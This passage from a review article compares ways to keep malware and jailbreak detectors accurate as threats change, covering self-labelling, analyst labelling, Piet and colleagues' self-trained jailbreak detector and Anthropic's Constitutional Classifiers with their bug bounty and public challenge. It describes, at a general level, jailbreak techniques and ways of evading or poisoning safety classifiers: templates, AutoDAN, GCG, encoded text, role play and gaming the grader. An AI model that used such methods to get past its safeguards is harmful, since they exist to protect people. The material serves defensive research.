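A later test with ADAPT supports this explanation. On EMBER, the classifier marked between 6.6% and 9.8% of samples from previously unseen families as harmless. It usually assigned the others to the wrong family but still classified them as malware, which is enough for a correct self-label. Alam and colleagues conclude that when a new family differs too much from the training data, analysts have to label some of its samples.

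### When self-labels did worse than no updates

Minnei and colleagues reached a less favourable result in March 2026. They used 137,500 Android apps from January 2020 to June 2022, in quarterly batches, and about 1.5 million Windows programs from EMBER, in monthly batches. They compared self-labels, true labels for a few selected items, and a combination of both, measuring F1 at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

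Self-labels alone usually made the detector worse than leaving it unchanged, and never clearly improved it. These are the average F1 scores, in percent, for a random forest, another classifier made of many decision trees. The figures for self-labels and chosen labels are the best among the methods tested.

| Updates | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Self-labels for 10% of new items | 78.0 | 60.3 |
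| Self-labels for 80% of new items | 77.3 | 56.1 |
| True labels for a chosen 10% | 84.5 | 90.4 |
| True labels for all items | 86.1 | 91.4 |

Several differences may explain why ADAPT did better. Minnei and colleagues chose their thresholds to fill a quota of self-labels, while Alam and colleagues tuned theirs for accuracy. Minnei and colleagues also kept every self-label in the training set, so an early mistake affected all later rounds. Finally, they fixed the false positive rate, so a method could not score higher by catching more malware simply because it flagged more apps. Flagging more apps accounts for part of ADAPT's improvement on APIGraph.

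The Windows data were also harder. Minnei and colleagues joined the 2017 and 2018 releases of EMBER, which had been sampled differently, so the detector faced an abrupt change. Self-training works best when drift is gradual. But MORPH recovered after the same transition and slightly outperformed a detector without updates, so the abrupt change cannot be the whole explanation. ADAPT's test on EMBER avoided the problem by using only the 2018 data.

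Classifiers updated with true labels for a chosen 10% of items scored nearly as well as those updated with labels for every item. The choice of items mattered more when fewer were labelled. When Minnei and colleagues labelled only 1% of the Android apps, the random forest scored 80.1% with BADGE, a method that selects items that are likely to change the classifier a lot and that differ from one another. It scored 76.0%, less than with no update, with a method that selected items only for how different they were. A few accurate labels can mislead a classifier if they come from unusual apps.

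Self-labels helped most when they supplemented a labelling budget below about 2%. Minnei and colleagues first retrained the classifier with the true labels added, then used it to self-label some of the remaining apps. By then it had already learned from examples of the new malware. With larger budgets, self-labels added little and sometimes did harm.

ADAPT also improved F1 scores only slightly once analysts' labels were available. When analysts labeled the 50 apps a month that XGBoost was least certain about, the average F1 score was 81.3% on AndroZoo and 88.7% on APIGraph. Adding ADAPT's self-labels raised these to 81.7% and 89.4%. On APIGraph, adding them reduced the share of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.55% but more than doubled the false positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%.

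Oddly, these 50 labels a month produced a much better AndroZoo score than the 68.3% achieved with true labels for every app. This may be because the analysts' labels accumulate, while ADAPT normally trains only on the original data and the latest month. If the test with all true labels followed the same schedule, it discarded most of its labels, and its score understates the benefit of full labelling.

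### Choosing apps for analysts

Chen and colleagues relied on labels from analysts and focused on which apps the analysts should examine. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks the apps the classifier is least certain about, so it misses confident mistakes. To catch these, the researchers also measured how similar each new app is to those already labelled.

Their classifier first converts an app into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives it a position in space. Training moves similar apps together and dissimilar ones apart, which is called contrastive learning. For two apps at distance d, the training penalty is:

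- d, if both are malware from the same family
- max(0, d − m), if both are harmless, or both are malware from different families
- max(0, 2m − d), if one is malware and the other is harmless

Here m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, two malicious apps from different families can be 0.8 apart without penalty, but a malicious and a harmless app at that distance incur a penalty of 1.2. This gives malware a common region with a smaller cluster for each family, and a new family is more likely to fall in that region.

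An earlier method, CADE, treated two malware families as no more alike than malware and harmless apps. When Chen and colleagues used CADE's approach to train a model on two families, about half of the samples from a third family, admogo, fell in or near the harmless region. When they used their own penalties instead, admogo fell in the malware cluster, although the model had never trained on it.

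To choose apps for an analyst to label, the system treats its own prediction for each new app as correct. It then calculates the average penalty between that app and its nearest labelled neighbours, and adds a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. An app predicted to be harmless that has several malicious neighbours gets a high total, so it goes to an analyst. The system uses the self-label only to measure this uncertainty and never trains the classifier on it.

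Chen and colleagues tried budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 apps a month. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for their method and for a linear classifier that used uncertainty sampling, which was usually the strongest of the earlier approaches.

| Labels per month | APIGraph, uncertainty | APIGraph, contrastive | AndroZoo, uncertainty | AndroZoo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7 | 89.2 | 63.4 | 79.9 |
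| 200 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| 400 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 85.8 |

On APIGraph, the contrastive method with 50 labels a month did as well as the best earlier method with 400. Some of the gain came from differences other than the choice of apps. The two systems used different classifiers, and Chen and colleagues continued training the previous month's network, while the earlier methods started afresh each month. Even with 400 labels a month, their detector missed 21.5% of malware on AndroZoo. A malicious app surrounded by harmless ones can get a low penalty, and then no analyst will examine it.

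Alam and colleagues later found the opposite ranking after removing duplicate apps from both datasets and retuning the methods. With 50 labels a month, XGBoost with plain uncertainty sampling scored 81.3% on AndroZoo, compared with 68.5% for the contrastive method. It was also slightly ahead on APIGraph. Chen and colleagues' strong results may therefore depend partly on duplicates or on how each method was tuned.

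Researchers still disagree about the best rule for choosing which apps to label. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder (2026) argue that there is no theoretical basis for expecting sampling near the boundary between classes to help a detector adapt to the apps it will face. Both kinds of evidence still show that a modest number of chosen labels helps a lot. In the AndroZoo tests by Alam and colleagues, labeling 50 randomly picked apps a month produced an F1 score of 62.5%, almost 19 points below uncertainty sampling with the same number of labels.

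### Rejecting unfamiliar apps

Some systems measure how unfamiliar an app is to decide whether to classify it. Transcendent compares a new app with the training examples of each class and calculates two values, credibility and confidence. Credibility is low when the app is unlike the training examples of its predicted class. Confidence is low when another class would fit almost as well. If the values are too low, Transcendent rejects the prediction and can send the app to an analyst.

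CADE measures how far an app's embedding is from the nearest known family, relative to how spread out that family is. An app far from every family may belong to a new one. On realistic data, though, the large class of harmless apps can surround the new malware and make it appear to belong to a known class, as happened with admogo.

These detectors identify possible gaps in the training set, but analysts still have to fill them. The operator must also decide whether users can install a rejected app while it waits in the queue. Blocking all rejected apps would annoy the developers of unusual but harmless ones, and allowing them all would let new malware through.

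Chen and colleagues adapted Transcendent, a test for drift, to choose apps for labelling. With 200 labels a month, a linear classifier that used Transcendent's credibility value scored 88.2% on APIGraph and 69.9% on AndroZoo. Uncertainty sampling, a simpler method, did about equally well, with 88.5% and 70.2%.

### Learning from unlabelled apps in other ways

Some recent methods try to learn from unlabelled apps without first labelling them. In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) criticise self-training because the old classifier makes predictions for the new samples without learning from them. They argue that these samples contain useful information even without labels.

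SEED pairs each unlabelled app with a similar labelled one and trains the classifier to give both the same prediction. It finds the labelled apps whose internal representations are similar to the unlabelled app's, takes the more common class among them, and picks the closest app from that class. If no labelled app is close enough, SEED leaves the unlabelled app out.

In practice, this is close to self-labelling. Let p be the classifier's predicted probabilities of the two classes for the labelled app, and q the same for the unlabelled app. The training penalty is −log(p · q), where p · q is the sum, over the two classes, of the product of the two apps' probabilities. If the classifier is certain that the labelled app is malware, the penalty becomes −log of the unlabelled app's predicted probability of malware, as if that app had the label "malware". A wrong partner can therefore do the same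 damage as a wrong self-label. When the classifier is less certain about the labelled app, the penalty has a weaker effect on its prediction for the unlabelled one.

SEED also uses analysts' labels. In the main experiment, 20% of the apps from the initial months had labels, and the analysts supplied 100 more labels each month after that. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried sending the analysts the apps that were furthest from the labelled examples, but most of these were harmless, which biased the classifier towards the harmless class. The researchers then chose half of the apps from those closest to known harmless apps and half from those closest to known malware.

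The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the test months, and a perfect score is 1. With the same share of labels in the initial data, SEED scored 0.810 on BODMAS and Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.613. SEED also scored higher on AndroZoo, with 0.855 against 0.780, but lower on APIGraph, with 0.930 against 0.948. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the difference on BODMAS just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

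When all the initial data had labels, the older method improved to 0.795 on BODMAS and 0.879 on AndroZoo. SEED's main advantage is therefore that it can work with fewer initial labels, and its results do not show that a detector can run without analysts.

### The "analysts" are mostly antivirus programs

In most of these experiments, no analyst examined the apps as they arrived. Chen and colleagues simulated an analyst by looking up each chosen app on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. For AndroZoo, they counted an app as malware if more than 15 programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. The tool AVClass2 then worked out the malware family from the names the programs gave the app.

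These labels come from a group of antivirus programs, so they are closer to teacher labels than to human ones. Analysts may have contributed to some of the programs' verdicts, but nobody judged the apps afresh for the experiment. The sampling rule also left out apps flagged by between 1 and 15 programs. Those are probably the hardest to judge, so an analyst would take longer and make more mistakes on them.

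Another problem is that antivirus verdicts can change as companies learn about new malware, and research cited by Amalapuram and colleagues suggests that verdicts may take weeks or months to settle. Chen and colleagues assume that the verdicts eventually converge on the right answer, and use the later ones. Their simulated analyst can therefore label an app from 2014 using knowledge that nobody had that year. A real service that needs labels the same month would have to pay for manual analysis or accept early verdicts that may be wrong.

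SEED can wait 1, 3 or 11 months before adding a newly labelled app to the memory of examples it uses for later training. A longer wait gives the verdict more time to settle, but leaves the detector without recent examples of malware. ADAPT's self-labels are available at once, so a detector could train on them until better labels arrive.

The budgets are realistic. An analyst who labels 80 samples a day would need two and a half days for 200 labels, and about 61 days for all of the roughly 4,900 apps that arrived in an average month of the 2014 APIGraph data. A budget of 200 covers about 4% of a month's apps in that year, but about 15% in the 2021 AndroZoo data.

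As in the spam experiments, no adversary adapted to the detectors. The malware experiments use time-ordered data with mostly realistic class proportions. However, an attacker who knew how a detector chose which of its own labels to train on could upload apps designed to corrupt its training set.

The final table covers Android apps from 2020 onwards. Scores are averages over each test period, so they can hide a collapse near the end. They are comparable only within the same experiment, because the apps, classifiers and tuning differ between experiments. An asterisk marks the ADAPT tests with 50 labels a month, which are not comparable with ADAPT's other rows. A dagger marks a score that is not F1. "Antivirus" means that settled antivirus verdicts were used in place of an analyst's labels.

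| Experiment | Method | Source of new labels | Labels per period | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues, MORPH | DroidEvolver++ | Self-labels | No outside labels | 23.3 |
| | MORPH | Self-labels | No outside labels | 53.8 |
| Alam and colleagues, ADAPT | XGBoost, never updated | None | None | 44.9 |
| | DroidEvolver++ | Self-labels | No outside labels | 34.7 |
| | XGBoost with ADAPT | Self-labels | No outside labels | 57.1 |
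| | XGBoost, fully labelled | Antivirus | All new apps | 68.3 |
| | XGBoost, uncertainty sampling | Antivirus | 50 a month | 81.3* |
| | The same with ADAPT | Antivirus and self-labels | 50 a month plus self-labels | 81.7* |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear classifier, uncertainty sampling | Antivirus | 200 a month | 70.2 |
| | Contrastive method | Antivirus | 200 a month | 80.5 |
| Minnei and colleagues | Random forest, never updated | None | None | 78.1 |
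| | Random forest, self-training | Self-labels | 10% of apps each quarter | 78.0 |
| | Random forest, chosen labels | Simulated analyst | 10% of apps each quarter | 84.5 |
| Amalapuram and colleagues | SEED | Simulated analyst and paired apps | 100 a month | 0.855† |

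## A jailbreak detector retrained weekly on its own labels

Self-labels worked much better in jailbreak detection than in most of the malware experiments. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own predictions, and over the next nine months it caught as many jailbreaks as a detector retrained on correct labels for every prompt. In several variations of the experiment, most or all of this benefit disappeared.

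### Ten months of dated prompts

AI companies don't publish their users' prompts, so the researchers assembled a dataset to stand in for a chatbot's traffic from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts that a user combines with a harmful request. From 188 archived copies of the site, the researchers estimated how many votes each of 76 templates had on each day, then drew ten jailbreaks per day at random. For about half of the draws, a template's chance of selection depended on its total votes, to imitate a novice who picks something well known. For the rest, it depended on how fast its votes were growing, to imitate an experienced user who follows trends. Each draw got a different harmful request so that the detector could not memorise the requests.

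Another 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, an existing collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers filtered and relabelled it, mostly by hand. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers generated a response to every prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the responses. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose responses it flagged and found 54 jailbreaks.

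This design probably makes self-training easier. The 3,000 draws come from 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, with only the request changed. Once the detector recognises a template, it will probably recognise most later uses of it.

### Self-labels matched correct labels

The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model from Meta. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of prompts, then either left it unchanged or retrained it every week on all the prompts collected up to that point. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it caught at two false positive rates.

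| Updates after the first month | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter rate, the detector without updates missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, and each retrained version missed 3. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. The margin of error was 20 per 1,000 for the detector without updates and less than 1 per 1,000 for the retrained ones.

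The self-trained detector also showed no sign of a late decline. In the last month, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the stricter rate, compared with 94.5% without updates. Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. But the test lasted only nine months, and errors in some self-trained malware detectors took more than a year to build up.

The "human labels" in this comparison are the dataset's reference labels. No annotator judged each week's prompts as they arrived, so the labels contain none of the mistakes and disagreements that real annotators would add. Self-labels therefore matched a nearly ideal alternative. However, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change the threshold.

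### Where self-labels fell behind

The researchers then varied the amount of initial data, the retraining interval, the choice of training items and the model. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector caught. The first three rows are at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and the others are at 1%.

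| Variation | No updates | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Retraining on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | – |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
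| Frozen Llama with a trained final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

**Initial labels.** At ten draws a day, a week of data contains about 70 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, and a month contains about 300. A detector that started with one week of labels and then retrained on its own labels could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without updates. Human labels made up for the poor start because later labels did not depend on what the detector had learned in its first week.

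With only one week of initial labels, the benefit of self-training shrank as the retraining interval grew, and it was gone at two months. A detector that waits longer has to label prompts that have drifted further from its training data. The interval seems to matter much less when the detector starts with more labels, since monthly retraining worked well after a full month of initial labels.

Retraining on everything takes a lot of computing time, so the team tried using only the prompts the detector was least certain about. With half of the data, the detector did no better than one without updates, and with a tenth it caught only 96.8% of jailbreaks. Uncertainty sampling, which selects items the same way, worked well in spam and malware detection, but there the correct labels came from outside the classifier. A detector that labels its own uncertain items trains on the labels most likely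 to be wrong.

**Model.** For the last row, Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a final layer on top of it. With human labels, this version caught 99.9% of jailbreaks, so the frozen model already provided enough information to tell the two classes apart, and the loss with self-labels must have come from the labels. The researchers suggest that small models adapt better when training can adjust weights throughout the model. That would explain why TinyLlama gained a point while the frozen model lost one, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The gaps of four to five points between self-labels and human labels are better evidence that a setup that works for one model can fail for another.

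Results for malware also vary by dataset. Amalapuram and colleagues found that self-labels came close to analysts' labels on BODMAS but remained far behind on AndroZoo. On APIGraph, adding more self-labels made the detector worse.

### Attacks the detector barely recognises

All of these tests used jailbreaks written by people. The self-trained detector mostly missed two machine-written families, AutoDAN and GCG. Piet and colleagues combined each of 32 AutoDAN attacks and 24 GCG attacks with 50 harmful requests, and about three quarters of the resulting prompts drew a harmful answer from a language model. The detector caught 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts.

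The researchers did not add these prompts to the weekly stream, so they did not measure what further retraining would have done. Retraining probably helps only if the detector already recognises most copies of an attack, and a simple calculation shows how sharp the divide can be. Suppose 100 similar new attacks arrive in one week, and assume that:

- every prompt enters the training set with its self-label, and all labels count equally
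- the attacks are so alike that a label on one affects the score of all the others
- nothing else in the training set resembles them

If the detector flags 80 of the 100 attacks, then 80 enter the training set labelled forbidden and 20 labelled harmless. A classifier trained on nearly identical items with mixed labels will score each of them close to the share labelled forbidden, here 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag all such attacks the following week.

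If the detector recognises only 14 of the 100 attacks, the other 86 enter the training data labelled "harmless", and retraining lowers the detector's score for the attack to 0.14. The detector then labels all 100 of the next week's attacks "harmless", which brings the total to 186 wrong labels and 14 correct ones.

If the operator sets the threshold at 0.9 to avoid false alarms, even the attacks in the first case will get through the following week. The operator could use a lower threshold for choosing training labels than for blocking prompts, but the training set would then include more harmless prompts labeled as jailbreaks.

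A few human labels can reverse the outcome if they carry more weight than self-labels. If the detector recognises 14 of 100 attacks, analysts would have to correct 37 of the 86 wrong labels to give correct labels a majority. If each human label counted as much as ten self-labels, seven corrections would be enough. Real attacks vary more than in this example, and the detector also learns from older examples, so the changes would be less abrupt.

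Low recognition rates also occur in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese company Sangfor's guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts and responses. When customers' traffic began to include requests for help with gambling, a category missing from the training data, the guardrail caught only 42.6% of them. When a new style of jailbreak appeared, it caught 97.4% of the attacks but flagged 66.9% of harmless prompts in the same style. If the guardrail had labeled this traffic for its own retraining, it would have marked most of the gambling requests as harmless and most of the harmless prompts in the new style as jailbreaks. The researchers studied these threats because the guardrail handled them badly, so drift is probably milder in an ordinary week.

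### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a monitor to find attacks that the detector doesn't recognise. It tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording, because any jailbreak template has to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

The monitor first checks whether the chatbot's response was harmful, which rules out most prompts with little computation. A language model then separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The monitor combines the rest of the prompt with each of ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and gives the resulting prompts to a test model. If the responses cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm excludes prompts that keep producing the same harmful answer whatever the new request is.

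The monitor needs no training or human labels, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of the effective ones, meaning those that drew a harmful response. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, but on the two new families it caught 51% of the effective AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the effective GCG prompts.

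Some of the monitor's false alarms occurred because the moderation tool flagged harmless text for words like "wound" or "abuse", and others because the test model sometimes answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The monitor also misses jailbreaks that work on the chatbot but not on the test model, and it can classify a prompt only after the chatbot has responded.

Piet and colleagues suggest sending the monitor's findings to analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training set. They advise against retraining on the findings automatically because of the false alarms. Among 1,000,000 prompts that include 5,000 jailbreaks, the detector would miss about 15 familiar jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the team's error analysis, the monitor found about 43% of such misses, so analysts would receive six or seven of them, along with almost 10,000 false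 alarms if the monitor's false positive rate stays at 1%.

The effort yields much more when a new family appears. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 jailbreaks belong to a family like GCG. At the measured rates, the detector would catch 60 of them and the monitor 295, so the monitor would find at least 235 that the detector had missed. Because these prompts resemble one another, software could group them before anyone reads them. Sangfor does this with unfamiliar prompts and shows its security team only groups with at least 30 members.

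### Are human labels unnecessary?

Piet and colleagues conclude from the main experiment that "human labels are not needed; self-training suffices", though they limit this conclusion to their setting. Even in that setting, the detector needed a month of labelled data to start with, and one week was not enough.

The researchers assume that attackers don't adapt, and they consider only human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work with many different requests. While cleaning JailbreakHub, they removed 1,036 role-play prompts that worked for only one purpose. They acknowledge that attacks tailored to one request or spread over a conversation may drift differently.

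The assumption of slow drift has some independent support. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, and that this did not change over time, which is evidence against a rapid arms race in complexity. But a new jailbreak can be as simple as an old one and still have little in common with it, so stable complexity doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise next month's attacks.

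An attacker who knows about the detector is a bigger problem. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used an automated attack to alter harmful prompts until a safety classifier scored them as safe. The classifier's own labels for the 49 prompts that succeeded would all have been wrong. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them, so teacher labels from another model would have corrected most of the errors. This advantage shrinks if the attacker targets both models. In a test where the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers, both scored 11 of 20 prompts as safe.

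Piet and colleagues' data may also have helped self-training, because the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts come from different sources. The detector could have learned to tell the sources apart by style or formatting. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research that found many such shortcuts in datasets for detecting prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in text a model processes. The same research found that detectors' measured accuracy was lower on datasets they had not trained on. Such a shortcut would make self-labels more accurate in the experiment than in a real service, where both kinds of prompt arrive through the same chat window.

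The reported false positive rates may not carry over either. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of one set of harmless prompts may flag a very different share of another. WildChat's conversations are real, but they come from one service in one year.

### Other ways to update automatically

No one seems to have independently replicated the weekly self-training experiment. Later research has mostly been on other ways to find and label new attacks.

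In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that an existing guardrail caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of those disguised with one method it had not trained on. Their system treats unfamiliarity as a sign of an attack. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from typical safe and unsafe examples, and if the prompt is far from both, the system trains on it as an attack. This can work even when the classifier would have scored the prompt as harmless. In tests with ten attack methods, the system identified 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar and typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a new method.

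These tests used only real jailbreaks for updates, which left out the hardest part of the problem. Users of a live service also make new kinds of harmless requests, and the rule would label those as attacks. Ming and colleagues found the opposite weakness when they retested the system. Its F1 scores were between 92% and 95% on three new styles of jailbreak, but it scored only 18.8% on misinformation about territorial claims. These prompts looked like ordinary text, so the system never classified them as unfamiliar and never trained on them.

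An operator could instead watch for signs of drift and ask people for labels when they appear. Leong compared the scores of a classifier's latest 100 prompts with scores from an earlier period, measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This raised an alarm in 86.8% of simulated shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. But most of these shifts were drastic, replacing harmless prompts with harmful ones. On more varied traffic, false alarms were more than five times as common until Leong recalibrated the system. A new attack that the classifier confidently scores as harmless would barely change the distribution, so it might not trigger an alarm.

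Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed an alarm specifically for new attack methods. For each prompt and each known method, it calculates p, roughly the share of that method's past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. It then computes

evidence = the smallest value, over all known methods, of the average of −log p for the last 10 prompts.

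The evidence is about 0.7 if the best-matching method gives p values of around 0.5, and about 4.6 if even that method gives values of around 0.01. The system raises an alarm when the evidence stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Because the system uses the smallest evidence value across the known methods, a switch from one known method to another does not normally cause an alarm once the older prompts have left the calculation.

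In the experiments, the alarm detected 46% of the unseen attack sources, and a version that used the full history detected 65%. Both versions assume a stream that contains only attacks, so a service would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Any attacks its detector missed would never enter the stream.

Sangfor's system combines automatic updates with a human check. The security team first confirms that a new threat is real and collects at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write around 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the labels go through further checks for errors. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easy ones.

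The easy examples were important. For gambling requests, training on only the hard examples gave an F1 score of 90.1%, compared with 98.6% when the system added easy ones. The labels did not come from the guardrail, so its own mistakes cannot explain the difference. So Piet and colleagues' detector may have done badly on the most uncertain half of its data partly because it lacked easy examples, not only because many of the labels were wrong.

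Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. They kept the human confirmation step because it makes the system harder to poison. The system failed on one attack, which was in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly, and the security team took over after two unsuccessful rounds.

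## Constitutional Classifiers: training data written by a model from a rulebook

Sangfor's language models write examples only after a new threat has appeared. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained a set of classifiers largely on generated examples from the start. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model generates the training data from a list of written rules, called a constitution.

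The classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

### From rules to training data

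The procedure runs as follows:

1. Developers write one list of rules for restricted content and another for permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the restricted list covers topics such as acquiring and producing certain controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes household chemicals, school chemistry and cooking.
2. A language model writes prompts for each rule, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers use a "helpful-only" model for this, meaning one without the training that makes Claude refuse.
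3. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software varies the examples. It translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers. They collected these from contractors, not from Claude's users.
6. They train the two classifiers, which are themselves language models, to predict the labels.

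The permitted list also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fake IDs and phishing. This classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons, so a phishing request counts as harmless.

### The label comes before the text

When a developer asks a model to write a question about scaling up the production of a restricted chemical, the label is "forbidden" before the model writes it, and every translation and paraphrase of the question keeps that label. Nobody has to read the examples to label them, so they take very little work to produce. The classifier's own mistakes also don't enter the labels, which rules out the self-poisoning that ruined DroidEvolver.

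Some of the generated text won't fit its label. Even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses or wanders off topic, and a refusal labelled "forbidden" would teach the classifier to block refusals. A paraphrase can also lose the harmful part of a question. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing generated attacks on a helpful-only model to confirm that they produce harmful answers.

Harmless examples can be wrong too. An early version of the training data included automated red teaming, in which a model writes new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The supposedly harmless prompts it produced were so close to the restricted topics that they made the labels noisier, and the researchers dropped the whole process from a later version.

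Generated text may also differ from what people write. The later version flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level set. The mismatch in style may partly explain the gap. Sharma and colleagues attribute it mainly to a small classifier's limited ability to follow technical material, since larger ones generally made fewer such errors.

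Gaps in the rules cause a third kind of error. Including examples written from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training set already had the contractors' harmless prompts. Most ordinary harmless prompts are far from the border between permitted and prohibited content, so the classifier needs examples of permitted chemistry to learn where that border is. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding harmless topics that a classifier kept blocking, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

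### Thousands of hours of human attacks

The first test was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype over two months, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries is the lower end of that range.

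None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers required only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew how the system was built, and most could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed. Many of the best reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the automated grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that gained points because of their length. But the full payment required only half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

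The prototype's biggest weakness was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks, but it is too restrictive for a company to offer as a service. An improved version with rules on the same subject refused only about 1.7% and did even better than the prototype on a sample of the participants' prompts. But those prompts were written to defeat the prototype, and nobody had attacked the new version directly.

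### A cheaper version and synthetic attacks

For the second test, Sharma and colleagues trained smaller classifiers on the chemical weapons rules. They expanded the permitted list, generated more data and used more kinds of variation. Then they created thousands of synthetic attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques with ciphers, translations and other changes to the text. A held-out set of 5,681 attacks used only techniques absent from the training data.

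Claude alone blocked 14% of the attacks, compared with more than 95% when the classifiers were added. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The refusal rate rose more, by 3.4 points, on real users' questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

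The researchers also compared the classifiers with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they simply instructed to judge each prompt and answer. The trained classifiers caught more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less. No comparison used a classifier trained on human labels, so the experiment shows that generated examples can produce a good classifier, but not whether human labels would have produced a better one.

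### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports a public test of a guarded version of Claude. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak it into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did on the last two days. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another came close to finding one.

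The most successful strategies included encoded text, role play and harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

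In both human tests, opponents watched the classifiers' decisions and adapted, which didn't happen in the spam, malware and self-training experiments. The challenge showed how long a fixed classifier held out against several hundred such opponents, but it didn't test an updated one.

### Judging the question and the answer together

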